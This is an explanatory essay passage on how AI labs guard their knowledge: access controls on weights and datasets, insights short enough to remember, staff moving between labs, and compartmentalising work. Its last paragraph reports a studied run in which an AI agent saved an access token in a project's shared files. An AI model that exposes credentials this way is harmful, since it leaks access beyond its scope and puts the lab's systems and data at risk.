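How a lab should protect its knowledge depends on the form the knowledge takes. Weights, datasets, collections of tasks and private tests are large files that nobody can memorise. The lab can restrict who may open them, keep them on machines that don't allow downloads, and watch for unusually large transfers. These measures don't stop someone from photographing a screen, as happened at TSMC, but photographing 300 billion tokens is not practical.

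Access control is less effective at protecting an insight that is short enough to remember. A researcher who leaves a lab can still remember "add QK-Norm" or the exponent in a learning-rate rule. The lab can limit how many people learn such an insight, but after that it has to rely on contracts, loyalty and the hope that the insight will soon be out of date.

Employees take their unwritten judgement with them when they leave. California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines, and in January 2026 several of its leading researchers went back to OpenAI. Employees can legally take their general skill to a new employer, but not documents. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at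 OpenAI.

A lab loses less when someone leaves if several people have learned the same skill, but then more people know its secrets. If the lab instead lets each researcher see only one part of the work, such as the data or the optimizer, each person knows fewer secrets but will find it harder to work out why a run is failing. A yield engineer who knows only etching has the same difficulty with failing chips.

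AI agents make this choice harder. An agent that searches a lab's records for the cause of a fault needs to read many of them, and it can leak what it has access to. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's shared files. Agents also give labs a new reason to record failed experiments, because agents can learn from them. These records preserve knowledge when a researcher leaves, but they also leave more for a thief to copy.
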